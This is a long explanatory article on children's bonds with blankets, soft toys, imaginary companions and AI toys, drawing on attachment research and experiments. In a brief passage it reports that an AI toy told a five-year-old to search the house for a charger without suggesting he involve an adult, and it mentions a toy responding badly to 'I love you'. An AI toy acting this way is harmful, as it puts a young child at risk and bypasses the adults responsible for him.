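# Children's attachment to toys, imaginary companions and chatbots, and what human-like machines do to their users

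## Attachment, anthropomorphism and pretence: the basic ideas

Young children form emotional ties to things that are not people. A four-year-old may say "I love you" to a teddy bear, an invisible friend and a talking toy on the same day. The bear is a security object, meaning a blanket, soft toy or similar thing that a child uses for comfort. The friend is an imaginary companion, a character whom the child has invented and regularly plays with or talks about. The talking toy is an AI toy, which converses using a large language model, the type of program behind ChatGPT. The child's bond with each may differ, and so may the child's idea of who is listening. Only the AI toy gives answers that the child did not make up, and at least one such toy has responded badly to "I love you".

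### Attachment in the strict sense

In everyday English a child is "attached" to anything he or she would miss, but psychologists use the word more narrowly. The British psychiatrist John Bowlby developed attachment theory with the American-Canadian psychologist Mary Ainsworth, who worked with him in London in the early 1950s. They held that babies are born with behaviour that keeps a protector close, and that natural selection favoured it because infants who stayed near a protector were more likely to survive. A newborn cries at nobody in particular. The caregiver's leaving begins to cause distress only around the middle of the first year, when the baby starts to move about and can keep in mind a caregiver who is out of sight.

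Attachment in this sense has four marks. I-LABS's *Features of Attachment Bond*, a teaching page from the University of Washington, describes all four and illustrates the safe haven and the secure base with a toddler at a playgroup:

- **Seeking closeness.** The child tries to stay near the caregiver.
- **Safe haven.** The child turns to the caregiver for comfort. When a toy makes a startling noise, the toddler runs and hides behind her mother.
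- **Secure base.** The caregiver's presence gives the child the confidence to explore. With her mother in the room, the toddler tries out new toys and meets new children.
- **Separation distress.** The child becomes upset when the caregiver leaves.

Some signs of attachment are stronger evidence than others. In *Attachments Beyond Infancy* (1989), Ainsworth described a wider class of ties called affectional bonds. These are fairly long-lasting ties to a partner who matters as a unique individual and cannot be replaced. A person with such a bond wants to be near the partner, suffers when they part without explanation, and would grieve if the partner died. All of this is true of a mother's bond to her baby and of many close friendships. For Ainsworth, attachment differs from other affectional bonds because the person draws security and comfort from the partner and can therefore move off with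 confidence to do other things. So a child's tears over a lost bear show that the bear matters to the child, but not that the child is attached to it in Ainsworth's sense. Better evidence would be that the child goes to the bear when frightened and plays more boldly when it is near.

Ainsworth distinguished a relationship, which involves two parties, from a bond, which belongs to one individual and rests on that person's inner picture of the partner. The fact that a toy or chatbot feels nothing therefore does not rule out a bond, although Ainsworth was writing about ties between people, and extending the idea to objects is a further step. She also did not count a mother's bond to her baby as an attachment, because a mother does not normally look to her baby for security. A child who nurses a toy is in the mother's position. Shah and Murphy-Reuter (2026), in *What we still don't know about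 AI and children's relationships*, describe two children aged 5 and 6 who named an AI toy "Gremmy", tied a bow round its ear and tucked it into a doll's bed. The children were showing affection and probably forming a bond, but their behaviour looks more like giving care than seeking it.

### The Strange Situation

The standard laboratory test of attachment is Ainsworth's Strange Situation, which puts a child of about one year under mild, controlled stress for about twenty minutes. *Ainsworth's Strange Situation Procedure* (van Rosmalen, van der Veer and van der Horst, 2015) describes its eight episodes. In the first three, the child and caregiver are together in an unfamiliar playroom, and a stranger then joins them. In episode 4 the caregiver leaves the child with the stranger. In episode 5 the caregiver returns and the stranger leaves. In episode 6 the caregiver leaves again, and the child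 is alone. The stranger returns in episode 7, and the caregiver in episode 8. The caregiver responds to the child when necessary but does not start any interaction, to minimise the effect of differences between parents.

The room, the stranger and the separations are there to set off attachment behaviour, and the two reunions matter most for the scoring. Observers note whether the child approaches the caregiver, seeks or avoids contact, or is angry, and how long it takes before the child goes back to playing. Ainsworth (1979), in *Infant—Mother Attachment*, described three main patterns:

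- Secure babies explore while the mother is there, explore less and often cry when she goes, and seek her out when she returns.
- Avoidant babies rarely cry at the separation and ignore or avoid the mother afterwards.
- Ambivalent babies are intensely distressed, then both seek contact and resist it.

Researchers later added a disorganized group. According to *The first 20,000 strange situation procedures* (2023), a meta-analysis of 20,720 parent-child pairs, 51.6% of children were secure, 23.5% disorganized, 14.7% avoidant and 10.2% ambivalent. The split was the same with fathers as with mothers.

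These tests also measure the effect of a secure base. Ainsworth and Bell (1970), in *Attachment, Exploration, and Separation*, watched 56 infants just under a year old. The infants explored less when their mother was out of the room than when she was there, and they cried and searched for her more.

The test has limits. Van Rosmalen and colleagues note that later research has given only mixed support to strong claims about how stable the patterns are and how much they shape later development. Ainsworth herself came to regret that researchers used the procedure without also observing families at home. The test is also hard to apply to other bonds, as researchers have done with dogs and their owners. Its four patterns sort attachments by quality, on the assumption that virtually every child is attached to someone, so even an avoidant baby who hardly cries counts as attached. Whether a child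 stays calm or gets upset when the bear goes into the washing machine therefore does not settle whether the child is attached to it. To find out, someone would have to frighten the child a little and see where he or she goes for comfort.

### What attachment is not

Liking is a much weaker tie than attachment. A child who likes a toy train will usually accept another just like it. Ainsworth cites the psychologist Schaffer, who proposed that the crucial sign of attachment is a baby's refusal to accept one person in place of another.

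Companionship is closer to attachment, and the line between them is blurred. Ainsworth thought that only some friendships include attachment. Army comrades are often attached, feeling safer together and anxious apart. Many other friendships rest on shared play or interests, which are not a basic feature of attachment. She cites interviews in which children of 6 to 8 described friends mostly as playmates who share, while those of 9 to 11 talked more about help and about company when lonely. A child can therefore have a constant companion, real or invented, and still run to a parent for comfort after a fall.

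A parasocial relationship is a one-sided emotional tie to a media figure or character who does not know the person. Children's television has long encouraged such ties by having characters speak directly to the viewer. Shah and Murphy-Reuter argue that AI toys are different, since a toy like Gremmy can respond to what a particular child says, store earlier conversations and offer praise or comfort. The exchange runs both ways, but they also point out that the toy has no needs of its own and nobody can hurt its feelings. The tie is still one-sided in that respect, so "parasocial" partly describes it.

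Emotional dependence means relying on a chatbot for comfort so much that it crowds out other people or is hard to stop. People often confuse it with strong attachment, but secure attachment tends to have the opposite effect. Ainsworth reported that babies who enjoyed being held by their mothers also tended to take it well when put down, and went off to play by themselves. She found no support for the common belief that attachment gets in the way of independence. The same distinction applies to adults who feel attached to a chatbot, because their conversations with it can either lead them back to other people or take those people's place.

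### Anthropomorphism, animism and pretence

The ideas above concern what the child feels, whereas animism and anthropomorphism concern what the child takes the toy, companion or chatbot to be. Animism is attributing life to things that are not alive. Anthropomorphism is attributing human thoughts, feelings or intentions to something that is not human. Airenti (2018), in *The Development of Anthropomorphism in Interaction*, uses the moon as an example. Seeing a face in it is only imagination, feeling that it looks back is animism, and feeling that it shares one's sadness is anthropomorphism.

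The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget held in the 1920s that children are animists by nature until about the age of 12, because they have not yet learned to separate their own mental life from the world. His evidence came largely from what children said. A girl not yet three who had scratched herself spoke of "the wall who hit me". A six-year-old told him that the sun follows people when they walk. Piaget knew that the children had never asked themselves his questions and might have made up some of their beliefs on the spot. He trusted their answers because children of the same age gave similar ones.

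Airenti rejects his account and argues that anthropomorphism lies in how people interact with a thing, whatever they believe about it. An adult may curse a door that won't open while knowing that doors have no intentions. The same person may treat a car as a machine one day and accuse it of betrayal the next, when it won't start. If she is right, neither a child's "I love you" to a bear nor an adult's "thank you" to a chatbot reveals much about whether the speaker thinks it has feelings. Her case is theoretical, though, and it is stronger for adults, whose real beliefs are not in doubt, than for three-year-olds.

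Pretence, acting as if something were so while knowing that it is not, explains much of what children do with toys. Festerling and Siraj (2021), in *Anthropomorphizing Technology*, conclude from earlier research that young children often pretend that a toy is human while firmly grasping the difference between imagination and reality. When a child talks with a toy bear, the whole exchange is pretence, and the child knows where the bear's voice comes from. An AI toy does answer, so the child does not need to pretend that it does, but remains uncertain what, if anything, is behind the answer.

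### Why people see minds in things

The most influential account of when people anthropomorphize is the three-factor theory in *On seeing human* (Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo, 2007). One factor is knowledge and the other two are motives.

One cause of anthropomorphism is that people know far more about being human than about being anything else, so this knowledge comes readily to mind when they meet something unfamiliar, especially something with human features. The theory's term for this is elicited agent knowledge. *Are you looking at me*, an article from Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, describes an experiment in a driving simulator. Participants whose self-driving car had a name, Iris, and a woman's voice rated it as more intelligent and trustworthy than participants whose car drove them in silence did. Children have even less knowledge of other things to draw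 on, which may be why they anthropomorphize so freely.

People may treat a thing as human because they want to predict and control what happens, a motive called effectance motivation. For example, a driver may plead with a car only when it fails to start. *Making Sense by Making Sentient* (Waytz, Morewedge and colleagues, 2010) tested this idea in six studies. In five of them, making a thing seem less predictable, or rewarding people for predicting it correctly, led people to attribute more of a mind to it. In the sixth, thinking of the thing as human made it seem easier to understand and predict, so anthropomorphism does appear to serve its purpose.

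Another factor in anthropomorphism is sociality motivation, the wish for company. People who scored as lonelier on a questionnaire were more likely to assign human traits to Clocky, an alarm clock on wheels that rolls away from its owner. That is only a correlation, but Waytz and colleagues also cite experiments in which people who were made to feel lonely then described their pets as more humanlike.

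A chatbot can engage all three causes at once. It uses human language, its replies are hard to predict, and it is available to a lonely person at any hour. *Anthropomorphism in Children's Interactions with LLM Chatbots* (Jayathilake and Ma, 2026) reviewed 35 studies of people under 18 and found design features that match each cause: a human-like persona, help that adapts to the child, and supportive companionship. It added a fourth feature, non-human characters such as fantasy figures, to which children also responded socially. The match supports the theory less than it appears to, because the review used the theory to sort the findings. The review also cites a study of text-based chatbots in which more frequent users rated the chatbots as more humanlike. If uncertainty were the main cause, one would expect more frequent users to rate them as less humanlike.

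### Four questions for comparing bonds

Any two of these bonds can differ in ways that the word "attachment" hides. Four questions bring out most of the differences.

| | Teddy bear | Invisible friend | Television character | AI toy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who supplies its words? | The child | The child | Scriptwriters | A language model, under a company's instructions |
| Does it respond to this child? | Only in pretence | Only in imagination | No | Yes |
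| Can the child control it? | Yes | Largely | Only by switching it off | In part |
| Who decides when it ends? | The child, or an adult who takes the bear away | Mostly the child | The child, parents or the broadcaster | The child, parents or the company |

An AI toy's words come from a large language model, a program that calculates how likely each possible next word, or piece of a word, is in a text. Developers adjust the model's billions of internal numbers until it predicts well across an enormous body of human writing, then train it further to give the kinds of reply they want. To answer a child, the system takes the conversation so far, along with hidden instructions that describe the toy's character. It picks a likely next word, adds it to the text and repeats this until the reply is complete. Other software turns the child's speech into text and the reply into sound. The toy can therefore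 say "I love you too" without anyone having written that reply for the child, because the model was trained on many similar sentences that people wrote.

The talking toy differs most from the bear in how much the child controls it. The child decides what the bear thinks. Parents have plans of their own, and from the age of three or four a child learns to bargain over them. The toy has no plans, but the child doesn't decide what it says either. Shah and Murphy-Reuter report that when Gremmy's battery ran out, the toy's voice told the five-year-old to find a charger, without suggesting that he ask an adult, and he began to search the house.

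A child can give up a toy bear or an invisible friend without anyone's permission, and can usually return to either. A bear may get lost or wear out, but its character stays as the child made it. An AI toy also depends on a company, which can change the toy's character through an update or shut down the service it needs to talk.

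## Attachment to blankets and soft toys

Many babies settle on one blanket, cloth or soft toy and soon refuse to sleep without it. Until the 1970s psychologists tended to blame the mother for this, according to Live Science's *Even Grown-Ups Need Security Blankets*. The British paediatrician and psychoanalyst Donald Winnicott had argued nearly the opposite in the 1950s, that a baby can use such an object only if its mother has looked after it well enough. Researchers still use his terms, but they have tested only parts of his account, and not all of them have held up.

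### Winnicott's transitional object

Winnicott gave a talk on transitional objects to the British Psycho-Analytical Society in May 1951 and set out the whole theory in *Transitional Objects and Transitional Phenomena* (1953). It covers the period of infancy between a newborn sucking its fist and an older child loving a teddy bear. Between about four and twelve months, the baby takes up something that is not part of its own body, such as the corner of a blanket or a bundle of wool, which Winnicott called the first "not-me" possession. It is a transitional object if the baby comes to need it for falling asleep and for keeping anxiety away. The term is narrower than "security object", and Winnicott said that he did not mean exactly the little child's teddy bear.

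He listed seven qualities of the baby's relationship to the object:

1. The baby claims rights over it, and adults go along with this. Even so, the baby has given up a little of its sense of total power, since a real blanket does not appear at a wish.
2. The baby cuddles it tenderly, but also loves it roughly enough to damage it.
3. It must never change unless the baby changes it.
4. It must survive the baby's love, hatred and sometimes plain aggression.
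5. It must seem to have some life or reality of its own, for instance by giving warmth or having a texture.
6. Adults can see that it came from outside. For the baby it came neither from outside nor from inside, and it is not a hallucination.
7. Over the years it loses its meaning, and the child neither forgets nor mourns it.

The object must not change, so the mother lets it get dirty and smelly. She knows that washing it could break the continuity that gives it its value. A talking toy whose character changes with an update does not meet this condition.

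Winnicott's claim that the object comes from neither outside nor inside rests on his account of the first months of life. A "good enough" mother at first adapts almost completely to her baby. She offers the breast at about the moment the baby wants it, so the baby can have the illusion of having created it. She then adapts less and less, at a pace the baby can bear, and the baby learns that its wishes do not control the world. The blanket becomes important partway through this process. The baby found it in the cot, but also made it what it is by choosing it and giving it meaning.

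Winnicott called this middle ground the intermediate area between inner and outer reality. He thought it mattered that adults leave it alone, and he described an unspoken agreement never to ask the baby, "Did you conceive of this or was it presented to you from without?" He believed that nobody ever finishes separating wishes from facts, and that art and religion later give adults the same kind of rest from that effort.

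His evidence was a handful of cases, the fullest of which concerns two brothers. The elder, X, never sucked his thumb, was hard to wean at seven months and needed his mother in person. At twelve months X adopted a toy rabbit, which he kept until he was five or six. Winnicott did not count it as a transitional object, because it never mattered more to X than his mother did. The younger brother, Y, adopted the end of a blanket soon after weaning, tickled his nose with the loose wool and called it "Baa". When given his Baa, he would suck it and calm down, and near bedtime he would fall asleep within minutes. From about the age of one, a soft green jersey could take the blanket's place.

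Winnicott offered these stories to remind readers of things they had seen themselves, and the stories can do little more than that, because he picked the cases, relied partly on what a mother and her grown sons remembered, and measured nothing. But he did make one claim that others could check, which was that if the mother goes on failing the baby for long enough, the object becomes meaningless too.

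### A blanket in a strange room

In 1975 the American psychologists Passman and Weisberg tested whether a blanket works as a secure base for children of about 32 months. Each child went into an unfamiliar playroom with the mother, a blanket, a favourite hard toy or nothing familiar. According to *Attachment to inanimate objects and early childcare* (Fortuna, Baor and colleagues, 2014), children who had the object they were attached to played and explored without distress for as long as children whose mothers were in the room, and for longer than children who had an object they were not attached to. The blanket's calming effect therefore depended on the child already being attached to it.

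Halonen and Passman (1978), in *Pacifiers' Effects upon Play and Separations from the Mother for the One-Year-Old*, ran a similar test with 48 infants and got a less clear result. Infants with a pacifier played more and tolerated longer separations than infants with nothing familiar, but they did less well than infants with their mothers. The pacifier helped even infants whose mothers had not rated them as attached to it, although it tended to help more when the rating was higher. Sucking itself calms babies, so part of this effect probably has little to do with attachment.

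A blanket is not always as effective as the mother. In *Attachment to Soft Objects*, Van IJzendoorn, Goossens and colleagues (1983) concluded from this line of research that an object helps only while the situation is not too stressful, and that children generally prefer the mother when they can choose between her and the object.

Van IJzendoorn and colleagues' own study bears on Winnicott's testable claim and on a similar guess by Ainsworth. She reasoned that the object is a substitute for a person, so a child must first be attached to a person, and she suspected that only securely attached children could make the switch. The researchers put 66 Dutch two-year-olds through the Strange Situation and asked their mothers about soft objects. Among the 60 children with complete data, 19 of the 47 secure children (40%) and 6 of the 13 insecure ones (46%) were attached to an object. This gives Ainsworth's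 guess no support, though with only 13 insecure children the study could easily have missed a modest difference. Insecure girls had objects more often than secure girls, and the pattern tended to be the reverse among boys, but I would want to see that repeated in a larger sample before drawing any conclusions from it.

*Relations between children's attachments to their mothers and to security blankets* (2004) reports a later experiment along the same lines, in which 67 toddlers went through the Strange Situation and then stayed in a new playroom with a stranger and their blanket. Attachment to the blanket again had no relation to security with the mother. But children who were attached to their blankets and avoidant with their mothers stayed longer than avoidant children with no blanket attachment, and longer than secure children with or without one. Perhaps avoidant children, who do not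 go to their mothers for comfort, rely on the blanket instead. This fits poorly with Winnicott's account, because the blanket seems to have helped most the children whose bond with the mother was insecure. It does not refute him, since avoidance is much milder than the lasting failure he described.

### How common security objects are

The standard norms come from Passman and Halonen (1979), in *A Developmental Survey of Young Children's Attachments to Inanimate Objects*. They asked the mothers of 690 children, aged from six weeks to just over five years, to rate their child's attachment to pacifiers, blankets and hard objects. To check the ratings, they first compared mothers' ratings of pacifier attachment with how much 16 infants sucked in a playroom, and found a correlation of 0.88. Pacifier use fell between 3 and 24 months, while attachment to hard objects stayed about level. Attachment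 to blankets peaked at 18 months and then declined. Van IJzendoorn and colleagues put the share of these children attached to a soft object at about 60%, and cite a Dutch survey that found 57%.

Elsewhere the figures vary enormously. Wang and Morisada (2023), in *Cross-cultural research on the appearance of transitional objects for infants*, collected earlier rates and set them beside surveys of mothers in Japan and Taiwan:

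| Group | Children with a security object |
|---|---|
| Rural Italy | 4.9% |
| Italians in Rome | 31.1% |
| Anglo-Saxon families in Rome | 61.5% |
| China | 16.5% |
| Korea | 18.0% |
| United States (compared with Korea) | 54.0% |
| Japan, earlier studies | 31% to 39% |
| Japan, 2016–17 | 50.2% |
| Taiwan, 2011 | 68.3% |
| United Kingdom | 79% |
| Urban New Zealand | 90.1% |

Some of this spread must come from researchers asking different questions. The usual explanation for the rest is that babies who sleep beside their mothers and breastfeed for longer get more physical contact, and so have less need of a replacement. *Parenting practices that limit transitional object use* (Green, Groves and Tegano, 2004) supports this explanation. Its sample was 275 mothers recruited through a magazine for followers of "attachment parenting", which favours constant closeness. Only 18.2% of the children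 used a transitional object, and use was lowest where mothers breastfed, fed on cue, shared a bed with the child and held the child until it fell asleep.

Wang and Morisada's Japanese data suggest the opposite. Of the 278 children who slept beside their mothers, 52.5% had an attachment object, compared with 35.6% of the 45 who did not. In Taiwan, sleeping arrangements made no difference. Contact may well matter, but a yes-or-no question about sleeping together is evidently a poor measure of it, and mothers who read a magazine about closeness differ from other mothers in many ways.

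Genes also affect whether children become attached to an object. Fortuna and colleagues asked the mothers of 1,122 pairs of Israeli twins, aged about three, whether each twin had an object that the child found hard to part with and carried almost everywhere. A third of the children did. Of these, 38% had a piece of cloth (usually a cloth nappy), 31% a soft doll or teddy, and 19% a blanket. When one identical twin had an object, the other did too 87% of the time, compared with 69% for non-identical twins of the same sex. The researchers used such comparisons to estimate that genetic differences account for 48% of the variation between children, and the environment that twins share for another 48%.

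Day care was one identifiable shared influence. Among children who stayed there until mid-afternoon or later, 35.6% had an attachment object, against 27.3% of those who went home around midday. This fits the idea that the object stands in for an absent parent, though day care explained only 2.2% of the shared environment's effect.

Psychologists have worried both about children who have these objects and about children who don't. Wang and Morisada describe a 1954 study by Olive Stevenson, who found a transitional object in 33 of 43 children and judged the other ten overly dependent. The best-known check on such worries comes from Dunedin, New Zealand. In *Children's attachment to soft objects at bedtime, child rearing, and child development* (1985), Mahalski, Silva and Spears interviewed and tested two samples of children between 18 months and 5 years, along with their mothers. Attached children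 matured and adjusted like the others, and their mothers did not differ in intellect, discipline or adjustment. The one difference was that attached children were more likely to have a sucking habit, and van IJzendoorn and colleagues found the same weak link with thumbsucking.

Fortuna and colleagues also cite a 1984 study that linked strong and persistent childhood attachments to objects with restlessness and impatience in college students. An excitable temperament, for example, could cause both the attachments and the later traits. Mahalski and colleagues warned that surveys cannot establish cause and effect.

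### The copying machine

Bruce Hood of the University of Bristol and Paul Bloom of Yale tested whether children would swap a loved object for a perfect copy in *Children prefer certain individuals over perfect duplicates* (2008). According to the University of Bristol's *Why children love their security blankets*, the experimenters showed children aged three to six a scientific-looking machine that seemed to copy any object. It was a conjuror's cabinet, and an accomplice behind a screen slipped in the duplicate. The experimenters then offered to copy something the child owned. For some children this was an object they slept with every night, and for others it was a favourite toy that they did not. Children could refuse, and those who agreed could choose between the original and the copy.

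A quarter of the children refused to let the machine copy their special object, and most of those who agreed wanted the original back. *The comfort of childhood toys and attachment* (2017), a blog article from Women's Health Today, gives slightly different counts. It reports that four children refused and 13 of the other 18 turned down the copy, which means 17 of 22 kept the original.

The ordinary toys were the control. Children accepted a replacement for a favourite toy more readily than for an attachment object, so a general distrust of strange machines cannot explain the result. Fear for the object might explain some of it, because a child who thinks the machine could hurt or swallow a bear has good reason to refuse and would mind less about a toy car.

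In a second experiment, six-year-olds saw the machine copy a metal goblet. Children valued the original and the copy equally when told that the goblet was special because of its precious metal, but often valued the original more when told that it had once belonged to Queen Elizabeth II. Hood and Bloom compare this to the way adults prize an authentic painting over a flawless forgery, as if an invisible essence of the artist were still in it.

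### Why only the original will do

According to the stand-in theory, which Bowlby also held, a child directs attachment behaviour to an object when the natural target is out of reach, as at bedtime. This accounts for the playroom results, the day-care difference and the preference for the mother when she is there. It explains less well why many children insist on their object on a journey or when ill, even with a parent sitting next to them, as van IJzendoorn and colleagues report. It also doesn't explain why a child accepts only one particular bear as a stand-in. Women's Health Today suggests that accepting the copy would mean accepting an impostor mother, but no result in the experiment favours that explanation over others.

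Touch and smell offer a simpler explanation. In the psychologist Harry Harlow's experiments of the 1950s, frightened infant monkeys calmed down and explored when an artificial "mother" made of cloth was present. In *From ontogenesis to clinical practice*, a sleep researcher attributes the soothing effect of blankets to their familiar smell, since toddlers so often fight to keep them out of the wash. Week-old babies turn towards a pad that smells of their own mother's milk. A foster child in *Understanding the Subjective Well-Being of 10-and-11-year Old Foster Children in Wales* had never washed the blanket she had owned since birth, because it smelled like home.

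If children cared only about how a toy or blanket feels and smells, they should accept a perfect copy. The copying-machine experiment seems to show that they care about more than this, but only if the children believed the machine copied smell as well as appearance. The published summaries do not show that they did.

In *Young children's preference for unique owned objects*, Gelman and Davidson (2016) offered 36 three-year-olds a direct choice, without the machine, between an old, visibly used toy and a new, more attractive one of the same type. In some pairs the old toy was the child's own, and in others the child had never seen either toy. Children preferred the old toy only when it was theirs, so they had no general taste for worn things. When they chose for the researcher, they did not expect her to share their preference. This fits better with a value that comes from the child's own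 history with the toy than with an essence in the toy that would make it valuable to anyone, as the Queen's ownership seemed to do for the goblet. Smell could also explain the preference, because the child's own toy smelled familiar and the new one did not.

Ownership might also contribute to children's attachment, but it cannot explain why the bedtime object was special. *Identical but not interchangeable* (2016) reports three experiments with 312 preschoolers, in which children said that a victim could take back her own property from someone who had taken it, but could not take an identical thing of his. In Hood and Bloom's experiment, however, the favourite toys also belonged to the children, who gave them up more easily than the bedtime objects.

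In a follow-up with a living animal, *Do children think that duplicating the body also duplicates the mind?*, Hood, Gjersoe and Bloom (2012) appeared to duplicate a hamster in front of five- and six-year-olds. The children thought that the second hamster had more of the first one's physical features than of its memories, and giving the original a name made them credit the copy with even fewer memories. Children may reason differently about toys, and whether they think a toy has feelings is a separate question. But a child who reasons this way about a pet could easily think that a new bear was not there on the nights they spent with the old one.

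The stand-in theory best explains why a child adopts an object at all, and touch and smell explain why the object is nearly always soft. The child's history with the object is the best candidate explanation for why the child refuses a replacement. The term "essence" describes this refusal more than it explains it.

### The four marks of attachment

Children who have a security object carry it around and resist giving it up. In *Human infants can override possessive tendencies to share valued items with others*, 33 of 48 infants were possessive about a treasured object from home, usually a stuffed animal, compared with 16 of 48 for an ordinary object. Keeping an object close is weaker evidence of attachment than it seems, because surveys such as the Israeli one count children as attached only if they already behave this way.

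The evidence that children use these objects as a safe haven comes mostly from mothers' reports. In Wang and Morisada's surveys, 111 of 112 Taiwanese mothers whose children had an object said that the child needed it for sleep, and 66 said that the child needed it when anxious. Among 162 Japanese mothers, 127 said that the child needed it for sleep and 85 when anxious, but 99 also mentioned play, so for some of these children the object was partly a toy.

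**Secure base.** Passman and Weisberg tested this directly, and the blanket passed, at least under mild stress.

Van IJzendoorn and colleagues included strong reactions to separation in their definition of attachment, so distress is again part of how they counted attached children. The refusals at the copying machine are better evidence of separation distress, because those children would not part with the object even for a moment, although they were offered a replacement.

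For some children, a security object therefore comes close to an attachment in Ainsworth's sense. It also meets her requirement that the partner be irreplaceable, although some babies accept a substitute, as Y did with the green jersey. But the object cannot notice that the child is frightened, so the child has to do both the seeking and the soothing. When the fear is great enough, or the mother is in the room, the child generally goes to her.

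## Imaginary companions

A child gets comfort from a blanket mainly by holding it, but can talk with an imaginary companion by supplying both sides of the conversation. Some companions are invisible. Others, which psychologists call personified objects, are toys to which the child gives a lasting personality, as Calvin does with the tiger Hobbes in the comic strip. Marjorie Taylor, a psychologist at the University of Oregon, spent nearly 30 years asking children about their companions. Most of what she and others found contradicts the earlier view among parents and professionals that either kind of companion could be a sign of a lonely or troubled child.

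### How many children have one

Researchers still start from Svendsen's 1934 definition, which describes an invisible character whom the child names and mentions to other people, or plays with directly, for at least several months, and who has "an air of reality for the child but no apparent objective basis". Svendsen deliberately excluded toys, but many later researchers include a toy if the child treats it as having a stable personality. In Taylor's work, a favourite doll counted only if the child described its character, for instance by saying "She is nice to me", according to the University of Washington's *Imaginary friends* (2004).

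Taylor and Mottweiler (2008), in *Imaginary Companions*, report that about 65% of children up to the age of seven have had an imaginary companion if toys count, and 37% if only invisible friends do. The higher figure comes from *The characteristics and correlates of fantasy in school-age children* (2004), for which Taylor, Stephanie Carlson and their colleagues retested 100 children they had first seen at age three or four, and it includes every companion a child had ever had. Far fewer children had one at any one time: 28% at preschool age and 31% three years later.

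The kind of companion changed more than the number did. Preschoolers based 52% of their companions on toys or other props, while 67% of the school-age children's companions were invisible.

Counting imaginary companions is difficult because often only the child knows about them, and young children can be hard to understand. When Taylor's daughter Amber was three, she began to talk about a boy called Michael Rose. According to Science Friday's *The Truth About Imaginary Friends*, Taylor thought he was a child at the day care until Amber mentioned his barn full of giraffes.

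For this reason researchers question the child and the parent separately. *A Developmental Investigation of Children's Imaginary Companions* (Taylor, Cartwright and Carlson, 1993) describes a procedure that others have followed with small changes. The interviewer explains that some friends are real, like the kids at school, and that others are make-believe, and then asks whether the child has a pretend friend. If the child says yes, the interviewer asks about the friend's name, age, size, hair and clothes.

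Children's and parents' accounts can conflict in either direction. The youngest child in the 1993 study denied having a pretend friend, but the parent had already described one called Bla-Bla. When the interviewer asked about Bla-Bla by name, the child replied at once, "Bla-Bla is my friend." Three other children described companions although their parents had said there were none. The researchers counted all three after checking with the parents that the descriptions fitted no real person the child knew.

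Davis, Meins and Fernyhough (2014), in *Children with Imaginary Companions Focus on Mental Characteristics*, used a similar method with 159 five-year-olds. Sixty-eight children described a companion, but only 34 of their mothers confirmed it. The other 34 children said that nobody else knew about the companion, and often that it was a secret. Two people independently judged whether each of these accounts was convincing and agreed every time. Depending on the rule, the same 159 children therefore give four different rates:

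| | Child's convincing account is enough | Mother must confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Toys and invisible friends | 43% | 21% |
| Invisible friends only | 30% | 14% |

Accepting the child's word is risky because a five-year-old might make up a friend on the spot to please the interviewer. But Davis and colleagues got the same pattern of results whether they included all 68 children or only the 34 whose mothers confirmed the companion, which suggests that most of the unconfirmed companions were genuine.

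Rates also differ between countries. Wigger asked 443 children in Kenya, Malawi, Nepal and the Dominican Republic the same questions, so differences in method cannot explain the spread he found. On average, 21% of the children had an invisible companion at the time, with 5% in Nepal and 34% in the Dominican Republic. Adams, Stanford and Singh (2022), in *Reconceptualizing Imaginary Friends*, compare these figures with 52% in a Swedish study and 63% in one of Taylor's, but warn that such comparisons are unreliable because definitions differ.

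Adams and colleagues also object to the word "imaginary". When a researcher named Mills tried to compare the companions of children in the United States and India, adults in India told her that children there never played alone and so had no need to invent a friend. The same adults said that children did talk to invisible companions, whom the adults took to be spirits or memories of a past life. A child raised with that belief might well say no when asked about pretend friends, so low rates could reflect the wording of the question as well as the children's play.

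### Companions who will not do as they are told

Taylor and Mottweiler's collection includes Nobby, an invisible 160-year-old businessman who visited between trips to Portland and Seattle whenever the child who imagined him wanted to "talk things over". Dipper was an invisible flying dolphin, covered with stars, who lived on a star and never slept. Cream was a tiny invisible baby who lived on the child's hand. A child may have several companions at once or in turn. The children in the 2004 study described between one and 13 each.

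Some imaginary companions come and go within a short time, while others last for years. When Taylor and colleagues interviewed their first group of children again after about seven months, the children described their companions as consistently as other children described real friends. Some details could still change, as with a companion named Mr. Ghost, who kept his white hair but had aged from nine to fifteen.

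Many imaginary companions disagree with the child or are not always free to play, although adults tend to assume otherwise. Children complain that their companions talk too loudly, refuse to share, want to play something else, or come and go when they please. One child said of hers, "She hits me on the head and puts yogurt in my hair." In the 1993 study, children used a toy telephone to invite their companions to the laboratory. One companion needed about eight minutes to get there from across town. Another came with an imaginary father, who took the only spare chair, so the companion had to sit on the child's lap.

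It is odd that a child cannot control a character he or she is making up. Taylor and Mottweiler do not think this means the child has mistaken the companion for a real person. Carlson suggests that this kind of play is useful because children can safely practise handling conflict with a partner who may or may not talk back. However, *The bully in my mind*, a study of 107 children aged three to eight, found that children with negative relationships with their companions were less socially competent, whereas good practice might be expected to help them get on with others. Children with negative relationships with real friends were also less socially competent, so perhaps some children simply quarrel with both.

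### Toys to look after, friends to play with

Children tend to relate differently to invisible friends and to personified objects such as toys. Tracy Gleason, a psychologist who has studied both, explains in Science Friday's *What Should I Do If My Child Has an Imaginary Friend?* that children often treat an invisible friend as an equal, but tend to be in charge of a personified object and more competent than it. In interviews, the mothers of 78 children mostly described invisible friends as sociable and friendly, but said that their children usually looked after the toys. Children often gave a toy a personality after simply acquiring it, while mothers thought that an invisible friend met a need for a relationship.

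Gleason says that children often look after their toy companions and treat invisible ones as equals. Cream, an invisible baby who lived on a hand, was an exception and had to be cared for. Looking after a toy is giving care, which Ainsworth did not count as attachment, though the same child may go to the toy for comfort at night. An invisible companion who is an equal is more like a playmate.

Children see imaginary companions as similar to real friends. In *Social provisions of real and imaginary relationships in early childhood*, Gleason (2002) asked 60 four-year-olds how much conflict, care, practical help and power there was in each of their relationships. The children clearly distinguished between these relationships, associating parents with practical help and siblings with conflict. They described real and imaginary friends similarly, except that they preferred the imaginary friend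 as someone to look after. Davis and colleagues cite another study in which children would rather play with their companion, or tell it a secret, than a real child who did not return their friendship, but did not prefer the companion when the real friendship was mutual.

Older children also mention comfort and help. For *I Just Started Pretending They Were There*, Davies (2016) interviewed seven children aged seven to ten. Their companions kept them company when they were lonely or bored, amused them and supported them emotionally. Most of the companions also helped with school work by giving answers or assuring the child that an answer was right. Since a companion cannot know anything the child does not, the child must be gaining reassurance or a way of talking through the problem. *The role of imaginary companion in the life of only children* reports interviews with 34 children who had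 no siblings. Some of their companions eased loneliness at bedtime, and some took the place of a sibling or even a mother.

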